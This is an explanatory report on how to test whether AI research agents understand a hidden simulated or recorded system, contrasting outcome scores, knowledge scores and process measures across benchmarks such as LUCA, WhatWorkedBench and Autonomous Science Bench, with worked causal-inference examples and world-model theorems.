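# Testing whether AI research agents understand a hidden system: interventions, predictions and process measures

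## What is tested when an agent investigates a hidden system

A research agent is a language model with tools that chooses experiments, reads their results and submits conclusions. People use such agents to tune software, analyse biological data and plan laboratory work, and mostly judge them by their final output, such as the best design found or the final answer. An agent can do well by that standard and still be wrong about how the system behaves. This matters when people apply its conclusions elsewhere, because a fix that worked by luck on one machine may not work on another.

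To test whether an agent understands a system, the evaluator must know the system's rules and hide them from the agent. Evaluators usually use a simulation, whose rules serve as the ground truth. The agent can run a fixed number of experiments. Most are interventions, in which the agent sets one or more variables to chosen values and records what follows. It must then answer questions that it could not have answered by looking up an earlier result. In *CausaLab* (2026), for instance, the same hidden equations govern two crystals. The agent can alter the properties of one and must then predict the frequency of the other.

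### One episode

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, built a simulated organism whose genes raise or lower one another's activity and together determine a few measurable traits. All the names are invented, so a model cannot rely on remembered biology. In the session they reproduce step by step, the organism has 20 genes and is ill because one gene or external signal is stuck in an abnormal state and has pushed a trait out of its healthy range. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (since overtaken by newer models), had to identify the fault and then cure it, using at most 31 experiments.

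The agent first blocked genes in groups of five to narrow the search, found that two of the four groups shifted the faulty trait, and went on to single genes. After 21 experiments, it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. It then blocked G012, and every trait returned to its healthy range, so the cure scored 1.0. The diagnosis scored 0.0 because the real fault was that gene G018 was stuck low.

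Both scores are fair. Each trait depends on several genes, so adjusting one gene can offset a fault in another. An evaluator who checked only whether the organism recovered would have recorded a success.

LUCA makes the split visible by requiring the agent to submit a diagnosis before trying any cure and not letting it revise the diagnosis afterwards. Without this rule, an agent could try cures until one worked and then infer the diagnosis from that cure. In this session, that would have led to the same wrong diagnosis, because the successful cure also pointed to G012.

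A single session proves little, but on organisms of medium difficulty, all seven language models that Gogleva and colleagues tested scored higher on cures than on diagnoses. The researchers have since fixed software faults that affect some of their results, so the exact figures may change.

### Outcome score, knowledge score, process measure

The 1.0 for the cure is an outcome score, which measures the result the agent reached, regardless of how it got there. The 0.0 for the diagnosis is a knowledge score, which measures what the agent can predict or correctly state about the hidden system, at the end or at set points during the run. LUCA also scores knowledge by having the agent predict the organism's traits after two simultaneous gene interventions that it never ran. A predicted trait counts as correct if it is within 0.10 of the true value.

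Process measures, such as the share of genes an agent tested or the number of experiments it ran before committing to a diagnosis, come from the record of what the agent did. They can differ greatly between agents that know about the same amount. When Gogleva and colleagues enlarged the organism to 640 genes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 predicted unseen interventions almost equally well, scoring 0.926 and 0.917, although Sonnet had perturbed 526 genes and DeepSeek 16. Guessing the baseline value for every trait already scores about 0.67, so both results are less impressive than they look. The predictions alone don't reveal how differently the agents worked, and someone who read only the experiment logs would probably have expected Sonnet to score much higher.

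*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) already scored each simulated science task separately for completing the task, taking relevant actions and gaining explanatory knowledge. In one task, the agent has to tune reactors by working out how a crystal's resonance frequency depends on its other properties. It earns procedural points for steps such as examining each crystal with the relevant instrument. It earns knowledge points for stating that the frequency depends on the densitometer reading, and that it equals 96 times the reading plus 102. A person or a language model grades those statements. The scores are not fully separate, because 6 of the 25 procedural points are for results, namely setting the right frequency and activating the reactors.

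Later papers use "process" to mean different things. *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025) contrasts outcome-based evaluation with process-based evaluation, which analyses the agent's action path, its reasons for decisions and its intermediate behaviour. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) is similar, as its measures of "epistemic process" mostly count the acts an agent executed and the propositions it stated. The "Process Metric" in *The Illusion of What If* (2026) instead extracts the causal links asserted in a model's written answer to a what-if question and checks whether they hold. The model does not investigate anything, so the metric measures its knowledge. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, use "process scoring" for a grader that reads the whole run but still marks it against the answer key.

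So "process-based" on its own tells a reader very little. Outcome score, knowledge score and process measure are the terms from here on.

### A working definition of understanding

People have long disagreed about whether AI systems "understand" anything. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they often differ less about the evidence than about what understanding requires. A benchmark can only choose a criterion and apply it, which does not resolve that disagreement. Under this report's working definition, an agent understands a hidden system to the extent that it accurately predicts the results of interventions it has not seen, states the system's rules correctly, and expresses uncertainty that matches its evidence.

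The emphasis on prediction has a basis in philosophy. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as something an agent shows by what it can do. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) summarizes the key ability as inferring how a phenomenon would behave under given circumstances, which is tested by asking what would have happened if certain factors had been different. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WhatWorkedBench*, let an agent take a limited set of measurements on a piece of software with several optional components. They define the agent's "experimental understanding" as the accuracy of its predictions about switching those components on and off. The predictions have to be about interventions the agent has not measured, because it can repeat a recorded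 result without understanding anything.

However, an agent that fits a flexible curve to its measurements may predict well but have the mechanism wrong. *EurekaBench* (2026) scores predictive accuracy separately from the scientific insights that an agent's stated mechanism supports. On its astrophysics problems, five agents had nearly the same average predictive accuracy (67.1% to 69.8%), but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

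The requirement about uncertainty exists because the evidence sometimes cannot settle the question. In LUCA's hard organisms, an average of 1.25 other faults, and at most 4, would produce exactly the same symptoms as the true one. When such alternatives exist, an agent that names the true fault with complete confidence has partly guessed, and a right-or-wrong score rewards the guess. One remedy is to work out what the agent could have known. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) quiz agents about a text-adventure world after the agents have carried out tasks in it. If an agent never reached the kitchen, they mark the question of whether the apple is there as non-answerable for that run. Another remedy is to ask for ranges. If an agent expects its ranges to be right nine times in ten, about nine in ten should contain the true value.

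This definition is operational and implies nothing about inner experience. The podcast Brain Inspired describes the account of understanding given by the philosopher Henk de Regt, one of Barman's co-authors, as depending neither on subjective awareness nor on things being true. Like de Regt's account, the working definition does not require awareness, but it is stricter about truth. A false theory may help a scientist to think, but an evaluator who knows the ground truth can and should mark a false rule as false. Anyone who thinks that real understanding takes something more can read "understands" as shorthand for predicting, stating and hedging correctly, without any change to the measurements.

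### Observing, intervening, and two meanings of "effect"

The definition includes interventions because observing a system and changing it can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency raises both her chance of eating a banana and her chance of getting a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas do not cause migraines, but her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she does not. Someone who only recorded her bananas and migraines would conclude that she should give up bananas, but doing so would not change her chance of a migraine.

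If a coin toss decides whether she eats a banana, eating one no longer carries any information about her potassium, and her chance of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats it (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). The coin toss is an intervention in the strict sense, because it overrides whatever normally sets the variable and leaves the rest of the system alone.

Interventions bring an ambiguity of their own. Take a hidden system with three variables and two rules:

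X2 = 2 × X1
Y = 3 × X2

If an agent raises X1 by one unit and lets everything else respond, X2 rises by 2, so Y rises by 6. This rise of 6 is the total effect of X1 on Y. If the agent then uses a second intervention to hold X2 at its current value and raises X1 again, Y does not change. The direct effect of X1 on Y, meaning its effect with all other variables held fixed, is 0, as expected, because X1 does not appear in the rule for Y.

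Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, writes the direct effect as the difference between the values of Y at the new and old settings of X, with the other variables held at the same chosen values in both cases. In a linear system, the total effect can be found by multiplying the coefficients along each causal path from X to Y and adding the products, a method that *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models* traces back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. The example has one path, so the total effect is 2 × 3 = 6.

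Suppose next that X1 also acts on Y directly, with a coefficient of −6:

X2 = 2 × X1
Y = 3 × X2 − 6 × X1

There are now two paths from X1 to Y, worth 6 and −6, so the total effect is 0. An agent that raises X1 sees no change in Y and may wrongly conclude that X1 is not a cause, even though each extra unit of X1 lowers Y by 6 when X2 is held fixed. Passive observation is even more misleading. If only X1 moves X2, Y is zero in every record, so X2 looks irrelevant too, although setting X2 directly would change Y by 3 per unit.

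Opposing causal paths rarely cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that in linear systems the coefficients that produce exact cancellation have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random would practically never produce it. Partial cancellation is much more common. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause thrombosis. In noisy data, partial cancellation may be enough to hide a real cause from an agent with a small budget.

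"Does X1 affect Y?" has two correct answers in both versions of the example, so a benchmark that doesn't specify which effect to report will mark some correct answers wrong. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, for example, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) explicitly ask for the direct causes of an outcome.

In a nonlinear system, a variable's direct effect can depend on the level at which the other variables are held, so a question about that effect must also specify the level. Pearl imagines a patient whose drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero, but it has one when aspirin is held at some positive dose. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the setting of another variable.

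### Process supervision and written reasoning

A process measure describes the experiments that an agent ran, without changing the model. It is easy to confuse with process supervision, a training method in which the developer rewards the model for individual sound steps of reasoning and not just for a correct final answer. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, credits the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* with showing that training that rewards only the answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach it. The LUCA episode raises much the same worry.

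Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is only the model's own account of its investigation. Zhang and Li warn that it need not reflect what produced the answer, since an agent can describe a valid analysis of the data and still give a final answer that does not rest on it. Flynt therefore scores the agent's recorded actions, and reports a case in which two language models acting as judges gave a plausible response 0.85 or more, although the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on. An agent's final statement of the rules does count towards its knowledge score, because the evaluator can compare it with the ground truth even if it does not describe how the agent reached it.

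## Separating a good result from knowledge of the system

In the LUCA session, the agent cured the organism but named the wrong gene. Benchmark designers have to decide in advance whether to score the result, the knowledge or both, and should tell the agent which. An agent that only has to find the best setting has little reason to measure settings that look poor, even though those measurements often reveal how the parts work together. It would be unfair to quiz the agent on those settings afterwards without warning.

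A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose a program has two optional components, A and B. The agent has measured the program's score with both off and with both on, and has to guess the score with only A on and with only B on.

| Setting | True score | Agent's table |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.50 | 0.50 (measured) |
| Only A on | 0.60 | 0.85 (guessed) |
| Only B on | 0.70 | 0.45 (guessed) |
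| Both on | 0.90 | 0.90 (measured) |

The agent recommends switching both components on, which is the best setting, so its outcome score is perfect. But its table also implies four effects, those of switching on each component when the other is off and when it is on, and all four are wrong by 0.25.

| Change | True effect | Agent's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switch A on while B is off | +0.10 | +0.35 |
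| Switch A on while B is on | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| Switch B on while A is off | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Switch B on while A is on | +0.30 | +0.05 |

B has a larger effect than A, but the agent's table attributes nearly all the improvement to A and shows B as slightly harmful on its own. Someone with room for only one component who followed the agent's advice would choose A and get 0.60, when B would have given 0.70.

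The true effects average 0.20 in size, less than the average error of 0.25. One way to score the agent's knowledge is to subtract the ratio of average error to average effect from 1, which gives 1 − 0.25/0.20 = −0.25 and counts as 0. An agent that had filled both gaps with 0.70, the midpoint of the two measured scores, would have scored 0.75.

A designer who decides to score knowledge must also choose which knowledge to score. The interaction between A and B is here the amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and its true value is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.10. The agent's table gives 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.05, which is also 0.10, because the errors in its two wrong guesses cancel. A benchmark that scored only the final choice and the interaction would give this agent full marks on both.

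### Predicting the effect of every option

The score of 0 comes from a formula in WhatWorkedBench, whose tasks are larger versions of the same problem. Ning and colleagues took ordinary data-processing programs and picked out four or six on/off options in each, such as rescaling the inputs or ignoring common words in a search. Four options give 16 settings, and six give 64. The dataset and random seed are fixed, so each setting has exactly one score between 0 and 1. The 36 tasks use 30 datasets and cover eight kinds of work, including forecasting, image restoration and finding heartbeats in a recording. The researchers ran every setting beforehand, so their ground truth is a complete table of scores.

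The agent can read the program's code. It starts with two measurements, one with every option off and one with every option on, and can request more up to a limit. In the main comparisons, the limit is eight of the remaining 14 settings in a four-option task and 20 of the remaining 62 in a six-option task. The agent can request measurements one at a time or in batches, and can run its own calculations in between. At the end, it submits a predicted score for every setting. The grader replaces the predictions for measured settings with the true values, so only the predictions for unmeasured settings can be wrong.

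Write u for the score of a setting. The effect of option i, given some arrangement of the other options, is

effect of i = u(i on, others unchanged) − u(i off, others unchanged)

Ning and colleagues call this a conditional effect, because it can change with the arrangement of the others. A four-option task has 4 × 8 = 32 of them and a six-option task has 6 × 32 = 192. The scoring then takes three lines:

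E = average of |predicted effect − true effect| over all conditional effects
A = average of |true effect| over the same effects
recovery = max(0, 1 − E/A)

A recovery of 1 means that every effect is exact. A recovery of 0 means that the errors are on average at least as large as the effects themselves. (If no option has any effect, A is zero and the formula breaks down, so the agent gets 1 for predicting no effects and 0 otherwise.)

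Grading effects instead of the scores themselves loses almost no information, because the full set of effects and one known score determine the whole table. In the two-component program, the score starts at 0.50 with both components off. Switching on A adds 0.10, and then switching on B adds 0.30, for a total of 0.90. Switching on B first gives the same total, 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20. The difference between any two settings is the sum of the effects of flipping one option at a time, so if every effect is within some error ε, a prediction about changing k options at once is within kε. A small average error does not guarantee this, because some individual errors could still be large. Asking an agent for a table instead of 192 separate effects also prevents it from reporting effects that contradict each other.

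Asking only once whether each option helps would miss that, in many of these tasks, the same option can help or hurt depending on the other settings. One text-search task has an option to count each word only once per document. This raises the quality of the search results by 0.160 when a second option, which reduces the weight of repeated words, is off, but lowers it by 0.084 when the second option is on. When each word counts only once, there are no repeats to reduce, so the second option has no effect. In 24 of the 36 tasks, at least one option both helps and hurts in this way, by more than 5% of the gap between the task's best and worst scores in each direction. With a 10% threshold, this is true of 16 tasks. Across all the tasks, 59 of the 172 options, about a third, reverse at the 5% threshold.

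Ning and colleagues first tried scripted methods. One picks eight measurements that cover the options and pairs of options evenly, then fits a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients. On the 22 four-option tasks, it chose an exact best setting 15 times. In 13 of those 15, it misestimated at least one conditional effect by more than 10% of the task's range of scores.

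The 15 exact choices are not much of an achievement. With ten of 16 settings known, an investigator who bought eight at random and recommended the best one seen would succeed at least 8 times in 14, or on about 12 or 13 of the 22 tasks. The 13 failures are also less serious than they sound, because one bad effect out of 32 is enough to fail. The method's average recovery on the 15 tasks was 0.634, so it had learned a good deal. Widening the tolerance from 10% to 20% raises the number of tasks on which every effect passes from 3 to 8 of 22, and at 40% it is 20. There is a gap between choosing well and knowing the effects, but its size depends heavily on how strict the evaluator is. The paper also gives a two-option case in which the choice is always exact while recovery can be set anywhere between 0 and 1, so a correct choice alone does not guarantee any knowledge of the effects.

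The language models tested were V4 Flash and V4 Pro, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With eight purchases on six of the four-option tasks, Flash averaged a recovery of 0.632 in one set of runs and 0.621 in another, against 0.627 for the scripted ridge method. Flash picked an exact best setting in 7 of 18 runs, though its instructions told it to prioritize the effects. Pro submitted a table in 13 of 18 runs, and a missing table counts as zero. In some of Pro's early runs, the provider had repeatedly refused requests before time ran out, and a zero for that reason doesn't measure what the agent had learned. The average over submitted tables is therefore worth reporting too, and for Pro it was 0.549 and 0.671 in the two sets.

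Flash and the script matched closely partly because, in all 94 valid submissions in the main study, the agents handed in the output of a ready-made ridge regression that came with the task. The agents differed from the script mainly in which settings they measured and whether they chose the regression with or without pair terms.

A low recovery can come from badly chosen experiments or from poor analysis of good ones. To tell these apart, Ning and colleagues fitted the same statistical method to the measurements of different investigators. They used ridge regression with pair terms and also a Gaussian process, which estimates an unmeasured setting mostly from measured settings that differ from it in few options. These are the recoveries on the six tasks:

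| Whose measurements | Fitted by ridge regression | Fitted by Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, first set of runs | 0.550 | 0.698 |
| Flash, second set of runs | 0.537 | 0.720 |
| Scripted ridge method | 0.627 | 0.669 |

The script chose better experiments than Flash when judged by the regression, but the ranking reversed under the Gaussian process. Flash's advantage there averages only 0.040 and could easily be zero, given how much it varies over six tasks. A ranking of investigators by their choice of experiments can therefore depend on the method used to analyse the data. There is firmer evidence that Flash did not fully use its measurements, because its own submissions scored about 0.08 less than a Gaussian process fitted to the same data.

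This changed in a later study of 12 four-option tasks with a different prompt and submission format. Flash wrote its own table every time and averaged 0.816, compared with 0.669 for the Gaussian process on the same measurements. Pro delivered 11 tables and averaged 0.754, compared with 0.691 for the Gaussian process. The agents could read the code, while the Gaussian process had only the measurements, so the agents' advantage need not come from better statistics. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks with six options and 32 purchases, where Flash delivered six tables out of eight and the Gaussian process beat all six.

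An agent's answer may also fail to reflect what it learned from the code. In some programs an option has no effect under certain settings, such as the width of a filter when the filter is off. In a test on four six-option tasks, Flash listed every such rule correctly, then submitted regression tables that gave different scores to settings it had just described as equivalent. When the researchers forced those tables to obey the rules, average recovery rose from 0.338 to 0.507. In a later test in which Flash wrote its own tables, seven of eight obeyed every rule. A knowledge score thus partly depends on the answer format, and the designer should check that the format lets the agent express what it knows.

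A more basic objection to the recovery score is that it gives effects among poor settings, which nobody would use, the same weight as effects among the best settings. Laboratories mostly want to know which untested designs are promising.

### Separate pass marks for discovery and learning

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests for that kind of knowledge and also scores the result. It has six campaigns based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. Over three or four rounds, the agent submits batches of designs to a program that stands in for a laboratory. In five campaigns the program returns the published measurements, and in the sixth it uses a predictive model from the original study. No one has the underlying rules, so the ground truth is a record of responses. The agent can test between 1.9% and 10.6% of the available designs, depending on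 the campaign.

One campaign concerns a nuclease, an enzyme that cuts DNA. The agent may test 384 of 20,000 variants. To pass the discovery gate, it must find at least 190 that are more active than the natural enzyme. These must come from at least 175 distinct families, so that the agent cannot pass by ordering near-copies of one good variant. After the last round, the agent submits a small program that scores any variant. The learning gate tests this program on 5,000 variants that the agent could not order. The agent succeeds only if it passes both gates.

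The learning gate uses a standard measure of ranking called normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. The grader sorts the held-out designs by predicted score, takes the top k (20 or 100, depending on the campaign), and computes

NDCG@k = (1/Z) × sum over places i = 1 to k of [true merit of the design in place i ÷ log2(i + 1)]

The merit of a design is usually the amount by which its true value exceeds a baseline, or zero if it falls short. The design in first place counts in full and the one in third place counts half. Z is the sum for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. This test is narrower than effect recovery because an agent can pass without knowing how the poor designs compare or how much each change contributes.

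Before testing any language model, Wen and Liu looked for strategies that pass only one gate, and found them in four of the six campaigns. The scores below are divided by the pass mark, so a score of 1.00 or higher passes.

| Campaign | Strategy | Discovery | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein sensor for lead | Order the catalogue's longest combinations of mutations and ignore all results | 1.10 | 0.70 |
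| Conditions for a chemical coupling reaction | Pick the 192 best conditions with the answers in hand, then fit a standard model | 2.28 | 0.86 |
| Catalyst for making propylene | Follow the original study's optimization procedure | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Magnetic alloy | Spread the measurements evenly over the iron-poor alloys | 0.54 | 1.13 |

The coupling reaction is the clearest example, because the standard model could not learn enough from even the best possible set of finds to rank new conditions. This is probably because a sample of only good conditions contains little information about what separates them from bad ones. In another campaign, on catalysts for splitting water, a greedy search for the best compositions gave a median NDCG of 0.407 on the held-out region, while spreading the measurements out gave 0.497. An agent with a fixed budget may therefore have to give up some discovery to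 learn more. That is a reason to tell it how much each counts, and Wen and Liu describe both gates in the instructions.

The pass marks come from simulations of many scripted strategies on the real data. Each campaign's reference solver had to pass both gates with at least 10% to spare. Strategies that ignore results, and models that use no new measurements, had to fail in at least 90% of random re-divisions of the data. No discovery gate could require more than half of the qualifying designs in the pool, and each held-out set had to contain at least k designs with some merit. In the nuclease campaign, random ordering finds about 76 active variants and the reference solver finds 278, so the pass mark of 190 lies well between them. The reference solver's model reaches an NDCG of 0.342 from the free starting data alone, below the pass mark of 0.42.

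The rules did not suit every case. For the magnetic alloy, the researchers raised the discovery requirement to 60% of a perfect score because a fixed rule about composition could pass at 50%. In the water-splitting campaign, the reference solver breaks ties by position in the list, so it passes on only 6 of 12 orderings of the catalogue, including the released one. An agent that fails this campaign may be about as capable as the solver but less lucky.

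Ten combinations of a language model and a coding agent then attempted each campaign three times, for a total of 180 trials, and passed both gates in 51. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing both in 72% of its trials, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 67%. No other combination reached half. Of the 129 failed trials, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate and 66 missed both.

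If Wen and Liu had scored only discovery, 85 trials would have passed, but in 34 of those (40%) the agent's model could not rank new designs well enough. The choice of gate also changes which AI model looks better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning gate in 11 of its 18 trials and the discovery gate in 5. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, passed the learning gate in 6 and the discovery gate in 11. On the magnetic alloy, Sonnet produced the best ranking of any trial but failed because it had found too few of the strongest alloys.

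The two abilities have a rank correlation of 0.47 across all trials. The pattern of failure varies by campaign. In the water-splitting campaign, where the held-out compositions contain more metals than any the agent can order, 13 of 17 failures were in learning only. In the lead-sensor campaign, 14 of 23 failures were in discovery only.

Pass marks make results easy to read, but they can separate trials with nearly identical scores. In the propylene campaign, one Opus 5.5 trial and one GPT-6 Astra trial both had learning scores that round to 1.00 times the pass mark, but one passed and the other failed. With only three trials per campaign, one such case can change the pass rate substantially, so it helps to read the headline rates alongside the continuous scores that Wen and Liu publish for every trial. They also acknowledge that models may remember the published data. The checks against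 predictors that use no new measurements don't rule this out, because none of those predictors uses information from the original papers.

### When success does imply a learned model

Defenders of outcome scoring can reasonably reply that an agent that succeeds in a wide enough range of situations may have had to learn how the system works, which would make a separate knowledge score redundant. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems to this effect.

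Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Someone then alters variables in the environment, for example by fixing or shifting them, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide again without practising in the changed environment. Suppose it makes the best decision after every such change and every random mixture of changes. Then, for almost all decision problems of this type, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including which variable causes which and with what probabilities. If the agent's expected payoff is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, its decisions still determine an approximate model. The errors in that model grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal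 links may be missing.

The proof uses the probabilities at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose decision 1 is better after change X, decision 2 is better after change Y, and the agent knows only that X has happened with probability p and Y otherwise. If an optimal agent switches from decision 2 to decision 1 at p = 0.25, the two decisions must have equal expected value there. So 0.25 times the advantage of decision 1 under X equals 0.75 times its disadvantage under Y, which makes the advantage three times the disadvantage. A sufficiently varied set of switching points determines all the probabilities in the model.

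Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To make good decisions there from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means a learned causal model.

The second theorem is about many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a finite set of states that the agent can fully observe, with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. They give the agent goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then an outside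 observer can work out each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer does this by offering goals such as "achieve this or that" and noting which option the agent pursues, since a competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 when n = 2, which is too large to be useful. It falls to about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. No bound is possible when all goals are immediate. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour contains no information about them.

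Any real agent seems unlikely to meet the theorem's premise, but the premise may be stronger than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still extract a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to less general agents, using only goals that offer two alternatives.

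A benchmark with a single objective is a poor test of whether an agent understands the system, because it records only one choice in one environment. When an agent picks the best of 16 settings, the choice is evidence only that the other 15 score no higher. In the two-component program, any two guesses below 0.90 would have led to the same recommendation. An immediate, one-off choice is closest to the case in which Richens and colleagues proved that nothing can be recovered.

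Testing the agent on hundreds of different hidden systems doesn't fix this lack of variety, because the theorems require many goals or many changes within the same system. They also concern agents that respond to a change without new trial and error. An agent that is allowed to run new experiments after each change can succeed by searching again, which shows that it searches well. The 2024 theorem also requires that the agent's decision not alter the variables that affect the payoff. LUCA's cures violate this condition, because blocking one gene changes others. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the condition, so it is a smaller obstacle than the lack of variety.

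Even perfect knowledge of what each decision does in one environment does not determine what those decisions would do if the environment changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. It gives two causal models that agree on everything anyone could observe under either treatment. In both, treatment 1 succeeds in three cases out of five and treatment 0 in two. The models differ if every patient also takes a drug that holds blood pressure at the higher of its two values. Treatment 1 then succeeds in four cases out of five and treatment 0 in one under the first model, while treatment 0 succeeds in four and treatment 1 in two under the second. An AI with either model would have the same flawless record before the change, so an evaluator could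 not tell from that record which treatment it would choose afterwards.

The theorems suggest how to build a better outcome score. Once the agent has used up its experiments, the evaluator can give it new objectives and changed conditions in the same system, and score each new choice. Changed conditions are the more demanding test. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two variables that change together is the cause, but it needs to know this when someone intervenes on one of them. These outcome questions are then about held-out interventions, and the agent answers with a choice instead of the number a knowledge score would require. Good answers still would not show that the agent can state the rules. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and make no claim about how the agent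 uses it or what it knows in any deeper sense.

One extra question would be enough to test whether the agent with the two components understands the system. If it were told that it could use only one component, it would choose A and lose its perfect outcome score.

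## Building the hidden system and the experiments the agent may run

Somebody has already run the program with only one component switched on, so an evaluator can ask the agent what happens in that case. Every knowledge score needs known answers like this, and where they come from limits which questions a benchmark can include. The designer must also keep the agent from recalling the answers, check that the permitted experiments can reveal them, and decide how many experiments to allow.

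### Where the answers come from

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, runs BroadBox, a collection of test environments for research agents. Its *Science sandboxes for AI scientists* divides the environments' sources of truth into "wet", "damp" and "dry". Wet results come from physical experiments, damp results from a model fitted to experimental data, and dry results from rules the designer invented.

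In the wet environment, MelanomaBox, the agent picks three drugs, and an automated laboratory applies them to melanoma cells and measures how many survive. This makes the test very realistic, but the laboratory returns only one number, with no explanation. The Broad Institute's *Which three-drug combination most strongly reduces LOXIMVI melanoma viability after 72 hours?* includes results from an earlier pilot, which measured survival after 16 hours. The top-ranked agent left out one class of drugs because it believed the cells lacked a particular BRAF mutation, and its combination cut viability to 54.1%. The second-ranked agent chose a drug from that class because it believed the cells had the mutation, and its combination cut viability to 61.4%. One agent must be wrong about the mutation, yet each predicted its own result to within four percentage points. The viability measurements rank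 the two combinations but don't show which agent understood the cells.

Physical experiments are also slow and expensive, so benchmarks contain few of them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an environment where agents operate a real atomic force microscope, with one task at each of four levels.

A fitted model is much cheaper to query and can predict results for a molecule that nobody has made. But the model's mistakes become part of the ground truth, so an agent gets credit for discovering a quirk of the model and may lose marks for correctly predicting what a real cell would do.

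The evaluator can also replay old measurements. The Broad Institute's *Build a sandbox* gives the example of a plate with 48 wells, each with its own drug and dose. The agent can look at a few wells and must then predict others. Most of Wen and Liu's campaigns work this way. The results are real and can be replayed without new experiments, but the evaluator can ask only about combinations that somebody has already tested, and the mechanism behind the results may still be unknown.

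Invented rules are less realistic than recorded measurements, but they let the designer work out the exact answer to any question, including questions about direct effects and about interventions that would be impractical in a laboratory. A designer will usually need invented rules to grade an agent's statement of the rules, but recorded measurements may be enough to grade predictions alone.

### Keeping the agent from recalling the answer

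Language models have read a great deal of science, so an agent may give the right law without having learned it from its experiments. The simplest defence is to hide the names. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, turned 97 problems from an existing physics benchmark into functions that an agent can query up to 100 times. The agent has to find the equation that links the inputs to the output. At level 1 it sees the full problem text. Level 2 removes the text, level 3 also removes the descriptions of the variables, and level 4 replaces their names with var_1, var_2 and so on. These are the success rates of three models from 2025, all long since overtaken:

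| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 62.9% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 12.4% |

The drop from level 1 to level 4 cannot all be attributed to lost recall. At level 1, an agent can in theory derive the equation from the text by reasoning, without remembering it or running any experiments. Hiding the descriptions also removes legitimate clues, such as units, that would rule out many equations.

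Level 4 doesn't block recall completely either, because its equations are still ordinary physics. An agent that sees the output fall to a quarter when var_2 doubles will probably think of an inverse-square law and can fill in the rest from memory. Later models may also have trained on the problems, because the set is fixed, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

A stronger defence is to change the law itself. For NewtonBench (2026), Zheng, Tam and colleagues altered well-known physical laws while keeping the units consistent. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity that weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) breaks down the 27 tasks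 in each area into three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three degrees of complexity in the surrounding system. In the more complex systems, the altered law is part of a larger set of equations, and the agent has to work it out from the behaviour of the whole set, knowing all the other equations.

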